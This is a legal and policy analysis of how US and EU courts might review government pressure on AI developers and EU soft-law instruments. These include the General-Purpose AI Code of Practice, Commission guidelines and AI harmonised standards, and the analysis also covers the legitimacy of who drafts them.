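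If the developer ignored the remark and the department responded with export controls, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, the developer probably still could not challenge them under the APA, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from APA review. The developer would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims, or argue that the department had acted wholly outside its powers.

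The First Amendment claim is more promising, but the developer would have to prove several things:

- Releasing the model is protected speech. Some appeals courts have treated software code as speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether this extends to AI models.
- The remark was a threat. "Unhelpful" sounds like persuasion. It would sound more like a threat if the official had mentioned a pending contract, or if the department had just restricted a competitor's model.
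- The developer delayed because of the remark. It has better evidence of this than the users in *Murthy* had, since it knows its own reasons. But an internal email saying that the engineers wanted another month of testing would badly weaken the claim.
- Officials are likely to do it again. A court will not issue an injunction over a single delay that has already ended.

Even a developer that proved all this would probably receive no money for lost sales. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech. The association in *Vullo* could seek damages because federal law allows such claims against state officials.

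Delay is another reason not to sue. Anthropic obtained its first injunction in 17 days, but it had published posts and a signed designation as evidence. The hypothetical developer would first need officials' emails and testimony, and its model would be on sale long before it obtained them. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's emergency request on 8 April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a conflict. In their order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult", so a company cannot expect a quick answer from precedent.

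Customers would also learn from a lawsuit that the government had doubts about the model. After the Pentagon's announcement, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A developer that has received only a private phone call can avoid most of this harm by staying silent.

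Suing does not always end a company's relationship with the government. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April, while both cases were under way, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. But few developers have a model the government wants that much.

A cheaper option is to ask the department to confirm its position and legal basis in writing. If it declines, the developer has some evidence that the remark was only advice and can release the model with less fear. If it replies with an order, the developer can challenge that order, but the request may have prompted it, so many companies will prefer to wait the month.

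### What users and rivals can do

Outsiders can sometimes sue over pressure on someone else. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued over notices sent to their distributor, and in *Vullo* the gun association sued over pressure on its insurers. In both cases officials had used an intermediary to silence the plaintiff, which gave the plaintiff a strong reason to go to court. A developer that gives in to pressure over its own model is both the target and the speaker, so if it doesn't sue, nobody else has an equally good claim.

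Users who wanted the delayed model would have to show that officials caused the delay, rather than the developer's own caution. OpenAI's public statement in June 2026 that it had limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request is the kind of evidence that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. But the Court in *Murthy* also held that wanting to hear a speaker is not enough to sue without a concrete and specific connection to that speaker. A business with a contract for early access might qualify, but an ordinary subscriber probably would not. A restriction lasting less than two weeks, as OpenAI's did, would also end before a court could hear the case.

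A company has a better chance in court if officials favour its competitor. Courts often accept that a company is injured when unlawful government action gives its competitor an advantage. For example, a small developer could argue that officials unfairly chose which companies got early access to a powerful model. It would still need a final decision to challenge, and it may not know what officials decided.

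Outsiders can also support someone else's lawsuit. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did trade associations whose members compete with it. Lin cited briefs of this kind as evidence that the government's measures were discouraging others from speaking. Defence contractors could probably have sued over Hegseth's ban themselves, since it was addressed to them, but they would have been suing their main customer.

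## Can EU courts review codes, guidelines and standards?

Much as in the United States, an EU court will not normally strike down a non-binding code or guideline before anyone has enforced it, but it may examine the text later, in a dispute over a decision that relied on it. The General Court hears most cases that companies bring against EU bodies. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court and answers questions from national judges.

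### Three routes to an EU court

| Route in the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Who can use it | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment (Article 263) | Member states and the main EU institutions; private parties who pass a strict test | Within two months | The court annuls the act for everyone |
| Question from a national court (Article 267) | A national judge who needs the answer to decide a case | While the national case is running | The Court of Justice can declare the act invalid |
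| Plea of illegality (Article 277) | A party to another case in the EU courts | As part of that case | The court disregards the act in that case only |

A company can seek annulment of an act addressed to it. For any other act, it usually has to show "direct and individual concern". Direct concern means the act itself changes the company's legal position and leaves those who apply it no real choice. Individual concern means the act singles the company out, which is very hard to prove. In *Plaumann* (1963), an importer of clementines failed the test because anyone could import clementines. Since 2009, direct concern alone has been enough to challenge a general rule that is not legislation and needs no implementing measures.

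National judges cannot declare an EU act invalid, so a judge who doubts an act's validity has to refer the question to the Court of Justice. A company that could clearly have sought annulment but missed the deadline cannot challenge the act later through a national court. This bar does not apply to a text that nobody could have challenged directly, so a guideline stays open to indirect challenge for as long as authorities use it.

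### From IBM to the French banks

The Court of Justice set the basic test in *IBM v Commission* (1981), holding that it could annul only measures with binding legal effects that clearly change the applicant's legal position, whatever their form. IBM had asked the Court to annul a statement of objections, in which the Commission listed suspected breaches of competition law. The Court refused because the statement was a preparatory step and IBM could raise its complaints in a challenge to the final decision.

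Under the Treaty, recommendations and opinions have no binding force, but national courts cannot ignore them. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a migrant worker in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases to claim compensation for a hand condition. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that Belgian judges had to take them into consideration, especially where they helped to interpret national law or supplemented binding EU rules.

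In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), Belgium asked the EU courts to annul a recommendation on protecting online gamblers. As a member state it did not have to show direct or individual concern, but it lost because the recommendation was not binding. The Court left open an exception for a text that is a recommendation only in name.

The leading judgment on guidelines is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Fédération bancaire française (FBF) v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021). The European Banking Authority (EBA) had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products. In September 2017 the French bank supervisor announced that it complied with them. The French Banking Federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, arguing that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines.

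The Court held that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines, because their wording was mostly non-mandatory and national supervisors could depart from them if they gave reasons. The EU legislature had given the Authority only "a power to exhort and to persuade". But a national court could ask the Court whether the guidelines were valid, because Article 267 covers the acts of EU institutions without exception. EU law did not require the federation to show direct and individual concern in the French court. Although the guidelines were not binding, the Court said it had to review strictly whether the Authority had stayed within its powers. It found that the Authority had, and upheld the guidelines, as the French supervisor ACPR reports in *Court of Justice of the European Union validates the European Banking Authority* (2021).

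An indirect challenge can also succeed. Gentile (2021) notes that *FBF* and *Balgarska Narodna Banka*, decided the same year, were the first cases in which the Court considered the validity of EU guidelines and recommendations. A depositor at a failed Bulgarian bank brought the second case, and the Court declared part of a Banking Authority recommendation invalid.

The national route depends on the national judge referring the case. According to Quelhas in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review*, the French federation later brought another case against Banking Authority guidelines, but the French court did not refer it.

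A commentary published by the University of Oxford (2022) criticises the Court for giving too little weight in *FBF* to the duty to comply or explain, which the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had taken more seriously. The AI Act similarly requires providers that do not follow the Code of Practice to show how else they comply. If the Court reasoned as it did in *FBF*, it would treat providers' freedom to comply by other means as a sign that the Code is not binding.

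Published guidelines can bind the authority that wrote them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), makers of heating pipes challenged cartel fines calculated under the Commission's own guidelines. The Court held that the Commission had limited its discretion by publishing the guidelines and could not depart from them in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. EU courts also let companies argue, through a plea of illegality, that the fining guidelines are unlawful.

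### Meta's challenge to a data protection opinion

Meta tested these rules in a case against the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In April 2024 the Board issued an opinion on "consent or pay" models, in which a platform asks users to either accept tracking for advertising or pay a fee. Meta asked the General Court to annul the opinion and order the Board to pay compensation, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024). It also argued that the provision under which the Board issued the opinion was illegal, according to the Council of the EU's *Case before the General Court of the European Union* (2024).

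In April 2025, the EU General Court dismissed *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* without a full trial. The official summary of the case classifies the Board's opinion as an "act not open to challenge" and Meta's compensation claim as manifestly unfounded in law. In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz quotes the court's view that passages containing words such as "should" called for "in-depth consideration" of the business models at issue and did not condemn them. He objects that the Board's guidance is non-binding in theory but "easily becomes the law in action".

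Meta appealed on 10 July 2025 (case C-454/25 P), according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). Meta argues that the General Court's reasoning was contradictory and insufficient, according to MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025). The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet. Its judgment could matter to AI companies because the Commission's AI guidelines, like the Board's opinion, tell companies how the issuing authority interprets the law.

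Meta's subsidiary WhatsApp had more success challenging a binding decision. The Board had issued the decision to settle a dispute between national authorities over WhatsApp, and the Irish authority then had to apply it. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) that WhatsApp could challenge the decision directly, and sent the case back to the General Court. The judges reasoned that the decision changed WhatsApp's legal position "without leaving any discretion to its addressees", as quoted in the newspaper Business Recorder. An AI company could use this judgment to challenge a binding instruction, even one addressed to someone else, but not to challenge guidance.

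### The AI Act's code, guidelines and standards

Article 263 covers acts of EU bodies, but independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for companies to sign. A challenge to the Commission's August 2025 opinion that the Code is adequate is therefore more plausible. A challenger could argue that the opinion has legal effects because it lets signatories rely on the Code. But the opinion doesn't require anyone to follow the Code or guarantee that signatories comply with the AI Act, so the General Court would probably refuse to review it.

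It is also too late to ask for review, because the two-month time limit expired in October 2025. The amended Article 56(6) requires the Commission to publish its assessment of any code. A new assessment of a revised Code would start a new two-month period, but one that merely confirmed the old assessment would not.

The Commission's guidelines for model providers would be even harder to annul, because they only give its interpretation of the Act, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. An indirect challenge on the ground used in *FBF* would also be difficult. The Banking Authority's power to issue guidelines had precise limits, whereas Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on the Act's practical implementation and gives a non-exhaustive list of topics.

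There is no known pending case against the guidelines. Press coverage of the Code's first year does not seem to mention one against the Code or the adequacy opinion, though a case can go unreported for some time.

The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity through an implementing act, which companies could probably have challenged. Providers that had not signed the Code could have argued that the act directly concerned them. They could make the same argument against common rules if the Commission finds the Code inadequate and imposes such rules under Article 56(9).

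Harmonised standards are easier to bring to court because the Commission cites them by formal decision. Member states can challenge these decisions, and Germany did so unsuccessfully over standards for wood and sports flooring. Companies find this harder because they must show that a standard they are free to ignore directly concerns them. But since *James Elliott*, national courts have been able to ask the Court of Justice what a harmonised standard means.

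National authorities also enforce many of the rules on AI systems, so the route used in *FBF* is available there. Suppose a German authority orders a company to withdraw its hiring software because it interprets the Act in line with the Commission's guidelines. The company can challenge the order in a German court and ask the judge to refer a question about the guidelines. Under Article 79(6), an authority that restricts a system must also indicate whether the problem lies in a standard. If the Commission agrees that it does, the Commission must open the procedure for objecting to that standard.

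General-purpose AI models have no equivalent national stage, because only the Commission can enforce their providers' duties. In practice, those providers can usually contest the Code or the guidelines only when challenging a Commission decision.

### A signatory that the Commission fines

A signatory accepted the Code voluntarily, so it has little to challenge until the Commission acts against it. Before fining a signatory, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Like the statement of objections in *IBM*, these findings are a preparatory step that the signatory cannot challenge separately. Once the Commission makes its decision, the signatory has two months to challenge it in court.

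Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice of the EU, which includes the General Court, "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines. In an ordinary annulment case, the court can only uphold an act or strike it down. Here it can also set a different amount, so a company that sues might end up with a larger fine.

If the Commission fined a signatory whose risk assessment followed the Code in every detail, the company could argue that it met Article 55 and was not negligent, since it used a method that the Commission had judged adequate. It could also rely on *Dansk Rørindustri* to argue that the Commission must explain why it departed from its published position. That argument would be weaker if the Commission had faulted how the company carried out the Code's measures, because the adequacy opinion did not cover any company's practice. The Commission can also change its position for the future,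 since it has to keep the Code under review.

A provider can be fined for ignoring a request for information under Article 91, so a court might well treat the request as binding and open to challenge before any fine. The Act does not settle this for AI models. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the new Article 75a distinguishes simple requests, which companies may decline, from requests by decision, which must mention the right to court review.

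### A provider that refused to sign

A provider such as Meta cannot ask a court to declare in advance that the provider's methods are adequate. If an official says during informal talks that they are inadequate, a court would probably regard this as a preliminary view. The provider has to wait for a decision before it can bring a challenge.

A provider may be able to go to court early if the Commission designates its model as carrying systemic risk. Designation adds the duties in Article 55, so the provider should be able to seek annulment of the designation within two months. Six months after designation, it can also ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new and detailed reasons.

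Otherwise the first act the provider can challenge is likely to be a measure under Article 93, such as a demand to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Act uses the word "request", but ignoring the measure can lead to a fine. Suing does not suspend the measure. The provider can ask the court for a suspension, but it has to show urgency, which means a risk of irreparable harm, and EU courts rarely accept lost revenue as such harm. A large company would probably have to withdraw its model while the case continued, or risk a fine.

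A provider that refused to sign the Code can argue in court that Article 55 does not require what the Commission demands, because judges decide for themselves what the Act means. It does not need to prove that anything is wrong with the Code. If the Commission had based its decision on the guidelines, the provider could also argue that the guidelines are unlawful. Its case may be simpler than a signatory's, since it never agreed to the disputed measure.

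### A rightsholder who dislikes the copyright chapter

A photographer who thinks the Code asks too little of companies that train models on copyrighted pictures cannot have it annulled, and the adequacy opinion does not change her legal position. If the Commission accepted a provider's weak copyright policy, it would have no obvious duty to address a decision to her that she could challenge.

Her right to complain is also limited. Under Article 89(2), in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, only "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, may formally complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. A newspaper that runs a search tool on the model could complain about the provider's copyright policy, but the photographer could not. The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, not just of the Code. Article 85 lets any person complain to a market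 surveillance authority, but the national authorities do not supervise models. She can still write to the AI Office, which is free to take up the matter itself.

Her strongest remedy is to sue the provider for copyright infringement in a national court. The Code does not change copyright law, so following it is not a defence. If the provider cites the Code as evidence of good practice, she can dispute its relevance, and a judge who thinks the case depends on the Commission's opinion can refer a question about that opinion to the Court of Justice. In 2025 a Hungarian court made a reference in a press publisher's copyright case against Google over its chatbot, though that case does not concern the Code.

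### A person harmed by a model

Someone who suffers harm after following a chatbot's medical advice has a clearer right to complain if the complaint is about the chatbot rather than the underlying model. If the same company made both, the AI Office usually supervises the chatbot and, under the new Article 75a, may investigate after an Article 85 complaint. If another company built the chatbot, the complaint normally goes to a national authority.

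The AI Office does not have to investigate. The Act requires authorities to take complaints into account, but unlike EU data protection law, it does not expressly let people go to court if an authority fails to deal with their complaint. A harmed person may do better by persuading a national authority to take up the case. If that authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and explain why if it will not.

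Complaints and fines do not compensate the person, who has to seek compensation in a national court. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. Departing from the Code would not trigger this presumption, because the Code is not mandatory, but it could still be evidence that the provider was careless.

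Consumer organisations have also been able to enforce the AI Act through collective actions on behalf of consumers since 27 July 2026, according to the *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. They could seek an order to stop a breach, or compensation, without waiting for the AI Office, but they would have to prove a breach of the Act itself. If the AI Office had already found that a chatbot broke the Act, its decision would help them, because the Office must publish the main content of such decisions.

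### Is full review of fines enough?

The Court of Justice considers the Treaty's routes to court "a complete system of legal remedies", and the AI Act gives this view some support. No company pays a fine merely for departing from the Code. If the Commission wrongly treats a departure as a breach of the Act, a court can cancel the fine. Judges will also understand the dispute better when it concerns a real model and decision. If companies could sue over every guideline, the Commission might publish less guidance, and smaller providers would know less about what it expects.

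This is a good answer for a company that can wait. Meta can keep its own methods, put its arguments to the AI Office and sue if it loses. Smaller providers may not want to risk a fine to find out whether a different method was acceptable. Like the American banks that comply with guidance, providers that follow the Code to be safe never receive a decision they could challenge. The indirect route is also slow. The French banks waited more than three and a half years for an answer on guidelines that their supervisor was already applying.

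Unlimited jurisdiction covers only the amount of the fine. When EU judges review the finding behind the fine, such as whether a safety test was adequate, they usually allow the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. They still check that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusions.

Review of fines also does little for the photographer or the chatbot's user. A company can go to court if the Commission is too strict, but if the Commission is too lenient and closes the file, there is no fine to review, and the people the rules were meant to protect can seldom challenge that decision in an EU court. They can still sue the company in a national court, but they have to prove a breach without the AI Office's powers to demand documents or test the model.

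## Who writes these instruments, and with what right?

Courts seldom review a code or standard before someone enforces it, so it matters who wrote it and what entitled them to decide its content. Political scientists usually judge this by three tests of legitimacy. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, describes two of them. Input legitimacy comes from a government that responds to the wishes of the people it governs, mainly because they can vote it out. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve those people's common problems. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials in the process between the two work competently and openly, answer for what they do, and listen to everyone affected.

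Schmidt argues that good results can make up for little participation, and vice versa, but that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure, however, can undermine both. When the Santer Commission resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts, the scandal overshadowed its work on enlarging the EU. Scharpf, by contrast, thinks that strength in one of these areas never fully makes up for weakness in another, and that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. Most people will accept a rule on plug sockets from a committee they have never heard of more readily than a rule on who gets a job interview.

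### How thirteen experts drafted the Code

The AI Office opened the drafting of the general-purpose AI Code with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees, including model providers, other businesses, civil society groups and academics. They could comment, but the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, appointed by the AI Office, wrote the text. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, count 13 chairs and vice-chairs and four versions of the text over eleven months.

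The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission. At working group meetings that November, participants could speak, ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions through interactive polls.

In each drafting round, the AI Office also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, which the European Commission justified by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code. The Act supports giving providers a larger role. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

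The workshops followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to all participants in the wider process. A charity could learn that someone had objected to outside testing, but not which company. Anonymity may have helped engineers to speak frankly about security weaknesses, but it also protected ordinary lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The chairs did plan to invite civil society organisations to further discussions of the third draft.

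The Code still compares well with most soft law on the throughput test. The public could read three drafts of the Code before the final text, but could read no drafts of the White House's pledges. The Code's input legitimacy is much weaker, because participants volunteered and nobody elected the chairs or could vote them out. National governments contributed mainly through the AI Board, which found the finished Code adequate.

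### What changed between drafts, and who complained

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, caused the sharpest arguments. It had two commitments for all providers and 16 on safety and security, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU GPAI Code* (2025) describes the draft's copyright duties as "diluted". The second draft had listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, but the third moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider.

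Civil society groups objected that the draft required too little. WITNESS's *EU AI Act* (2025) argued that the changes to transparency, risk assessment and copyright undermined fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) thought the draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". CAIDP had belonged to three of the four working groups, so it was objecting to the draft rather than to being shut out by the AI Office. It had lost the argument, which can happen in a fair process.

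Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen that same month. They said that using a code to narrow a text the legislature had agreed was dangerous and undemocratic. This charge is more serious because it concerns the drafters' authority as well as their judgement. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the drafters had no power to shorten that list.

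Industry complained that the same draft was too demanding. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that technology trade bodies still saw serious problems with copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments.

The final Code of July 2025 gave each side something. It requires signatories to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the parliamentarians recovered part of what they wanted. Companies obtained a shorter text, with 12 commitments instead of 18, partly because some were merged. The Code also dropped a copyright measure on data that providers obtained from others, and limited the duty to use outside evaluators to certain circumstances.

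Whistleblower protection shrank too. According to techUK (2025), a British industry body, the third draft called for whistleblowing channels at providers of models with systemic risk. Soder and Prović note that the final text refers only to the existing EU whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States, where several of the largest signatories are based. The chairs made these last changes after written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025. They held further discussions but did not publish another full draft for comment, so most participants first saw the final compromises when it was too late to influence them.

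After publication, a coalition of rightsholders' organisations complained that the drafters had largely ignored their views. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code went beyond the Act. Joel Kaplan's statement for the company, which the law firm UGGC Avocats reproduces, also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock". Complaints from both directions are weak evidence that the code is balanced, although officials sometimes treat them that way. The copyright chapter could be too weak even if some of the safety measures go beyond the Act.

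The Commission's standard reply was that independent experts had written the Code. This helps against the charge of official bias, but it does not answer the parliamentarians, since independent experts have even less authority than the Commission to narrow a statute. The Commission's opinion that the Code is adequate is a better answer, because with it the Commission took responsibility for the text, but the opinion came too late to change the Code.

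### Who sits on the AI standards committee

National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up for AI. The committee's online platform shows which body sent each expert but not who employs them, and the committee's code of conduct discourages participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission has no official figures on whom the members represent.

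Corporate Europe Observatory made its own count, which Kroet reported in January 2025. Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society made up 9 per cent.

The European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both claims could be true if the questionnaire counted the 24 consultants as independents, because without them company staff are only 38 per cent of the members in Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The dispute would then be about whom the consultants work for, and only a public list of their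 clients could settle it.

National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so the number of seats also matters less than it seems to. People have more influence in the working groups, where they can attend every meeting and propose wording. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, chairs the group drafting the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

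Taking part is expensive, mostly because of the time it takes. If a charity pays an expert €80,000 a year and she spends two days a week on JTC 21, her time costs the charity €32,000 a year before travel, and the process has already run for several years. A company that sells hiring software can treat the same sum as an investment, since the resulting standards will affect its business. Soder and Prović add that standards bodies' participation fees can exclude smaller organisations.

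The EU offsets some of this. The Commission says it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS, €366,000 to the trade unions and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that cost, slow procedures and a lack of expertise still hold such groups back. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

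### What the Ombudsman asked for

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. That July the group complained to the Ombudsman, contrasting this statement with the *James Elliott* judgment, which had stressed the Commission's control over harmonised standards. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete and that it accepted a duty to monitor the work.

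The complaint also proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but it doesn't justify keeping their interests secret. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing a list of experts' employers would hardly threaten that model, which depends on selling standards.

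European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not satisfied at first, and in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal tools the Commission had to demand more openness. She noted that the Court of Justice had required disclosure of finished harmonised standards but had not considered agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that the Court's reasoning doesn't apply to drafts and minutes because they are not part of EU law.

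The European Ombudsman's decision in November cleared the Commission but suggested ways to make the process more transparent. Two days later, she publicised the suggestions in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot compel the Commission to follow them, and the Commission cannot easily compel CEN and CENELEC either. But it has considerable leverage over both organisations because they want it to cite their standards.

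### Should standards experts settle questions about fundamental rights?

An employer uses software to rank 100 men and 100 women for a job. Sixty of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's requirements. If the software selects exactly those 90 people, it makes no mistakes, but it selects men at twice the rate of women. If it had to select 45 of each, it would reject 15 qualified men and accept 15 women who do not meet the requirements. A statistician can calculate both results but can't determine from statistics alone which is fairer. That depends partly on whether the employer's requirements are justified. Under EU equality law, a neutral requirement that puts women at a disadvantage is lawful only if the employer can justify it objectively, and courts decide this case by case.

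The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards makes the problem worse. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices but also avoid interpreting the law. A standard on discrimination can't do both, because setting a maximum difference between men and women interprets equality law, while setting none leaves the choice to each provider.

Drafters may therefore prefer to require providers to measure differences, document them and explain their decisions. This keeps the experts within their competence, but someone must still decide how much inequality is acceptable, and in practice the company selling the software will decide first. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer such legal and political questions.

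Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) that standards turn ethical choices into matters of technical compliance, removed from public debate, and that ordinary citizens should take part in making them. The criticism fits the hiring example well but is less convincing as a general account, because much of what JTC 21 writes concerns logging, documentation and test methods, on which few citizens have a view. Unver's discussion of codes covers voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk systems, not the general-purpose AI Code or its drafting.

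The Commission can catch a bad value judgement in a standard if it looks for one. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, could satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, and rejected it because its concept of risk and overall objective were too different from the Act's. The standard deals largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people.

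Experts should decide how to measure a difference in treatment, but people who answer to voters should decide how large a difference the law will tolerate. Legislators could write such limits into laws for particular sectors, or the Commission could adopt common specifications after a vote by member states. Neither has happened for hiring software, so the standards committee is likely to face the question of where to set the limit.

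### The limits on handing over rule-making

The EU's main constitutional limit on delegating power comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scrap-metal price scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment under the scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could review against objective criteria, and not a discretion wide enough to make economic policy. In 2014 the Court relaxed the doctrine somewhat when it upheld a power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling. But it stressed that the legislature had created that regulator and defined its power precisely, and that the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

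CEN and CENELEC are private too, and deciding how to test for discrimination involves real discretion. But *Meroni* dealt with power over firms that had to pay, whereas nobody has to follow a harmonised standard. A standard also gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it. The Advocate General in *James Elliott* described the system as a controlled delegation to a private body. The Court did not decide the case on that basis, but it relied on the Commission's control over standards to treat them as part of EU law.

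That control is weaker than it sounds because, as the Commission reads the law, it does not cover a standard's technical content. If a standard contains a debatable choice about fairness, the Commission can only accept the standard, send it back or leave companies without it. Leaving companies without a standard is unattractive when the standards are already late. A challenger would have the best *Meroni* argument if the Commission had cited such a standard without examining the choice. The argument hardly applies to the Code, since the Commission's opinion on it imposes no duty on anyone.

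In the United States, the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand its lawmaking power to others. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute gives officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935. One of those cases, *Schechter Poultry*, concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let trade associations propose "codes of fair competition" that became binding on a whole trade once the President approved them. The Schechter brothers, who were poultry dealers, were appealing criminal convictions for breaking one of these codes. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else.

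*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how little the doctrine now prohibits. The Federal Communications Commission used a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme because Congress had given enough guidance, and because the company only advised while the agency made the decisions.

Voluntary AI instruments mostly escape this doctrine because Congress has delegated nothing. The companies that signed the Joint Commitment of September 2026 used no statutory power, and the June order on frontier models disclaims any power to license. Oddly, a law telling an agency to write binding AI safety rules would have to contain an intelligible principle, but the government can phone a developer and ask it to wait without one. The doctrine would become relevant if Congress made the Joint Commitment compulsory and let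 the signatories' meetings set its standards for every developer. That would resemble *Carter Coal*, unless an agency had the final decision.

The European Commission's former power to give a code general validity was closer to the *Schechter* model, although member states would have voted first.

### Where authorisation, expertise and the right to refuse are good answers

The best case against these instruments concerns people like job applicants, not companies. Meta could refuse the Code and did, but an applicant cannot refuse to be ranked by software that follows a standard she had no part in writing. She did not elect the drafters, cannot read the minutes of their meetings, and has few routes to court if the standard is too lenient. By Scharpf's reasoning, rules that affect interests as important as hers need strong justification, yet the drafters consulted the companies more closely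 than they consulted people like her.

Defenders can reply that an elected legislature chose this method. Parliament and the Council authorised codes in Article 56 and standards in Article 40, and set the requirements that both must serve. Scharpf accepts a similar argument for independent agencies such as central banks, because legislation defines their purposes and the legislature can revoke their independence. The EU legislature showed in July 2026 that it can change these arrangements. Few people can design a test of whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, and hardly any of them are members of Parliament. Finally, nobody is legally required to follow the drafters' text.

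This reply is convincing for most of the Code. The chapters on documentation and model security fill in duties that the legislature clearly imposed, and writing them required knowledge that it lacked. The reply is weaker where the drafters chose which harms every signatory must assess, because that choice affects the public and depends on values as well as expertise. Parliament also has limited power to correct such a choice. It can object, but it cannot amend the Act on its own initiative, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

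Experts have a good claim to set the standards' methods of measurement, but not acceptable levels of discrimination. The legislature authorised them to specify its requirements, but there is little sign that it considered them qualified to decide how unequal a hiring tool's results may be. A company's right to depart from the standard does not help job applicants, because the company must still comply with the Act in another way.

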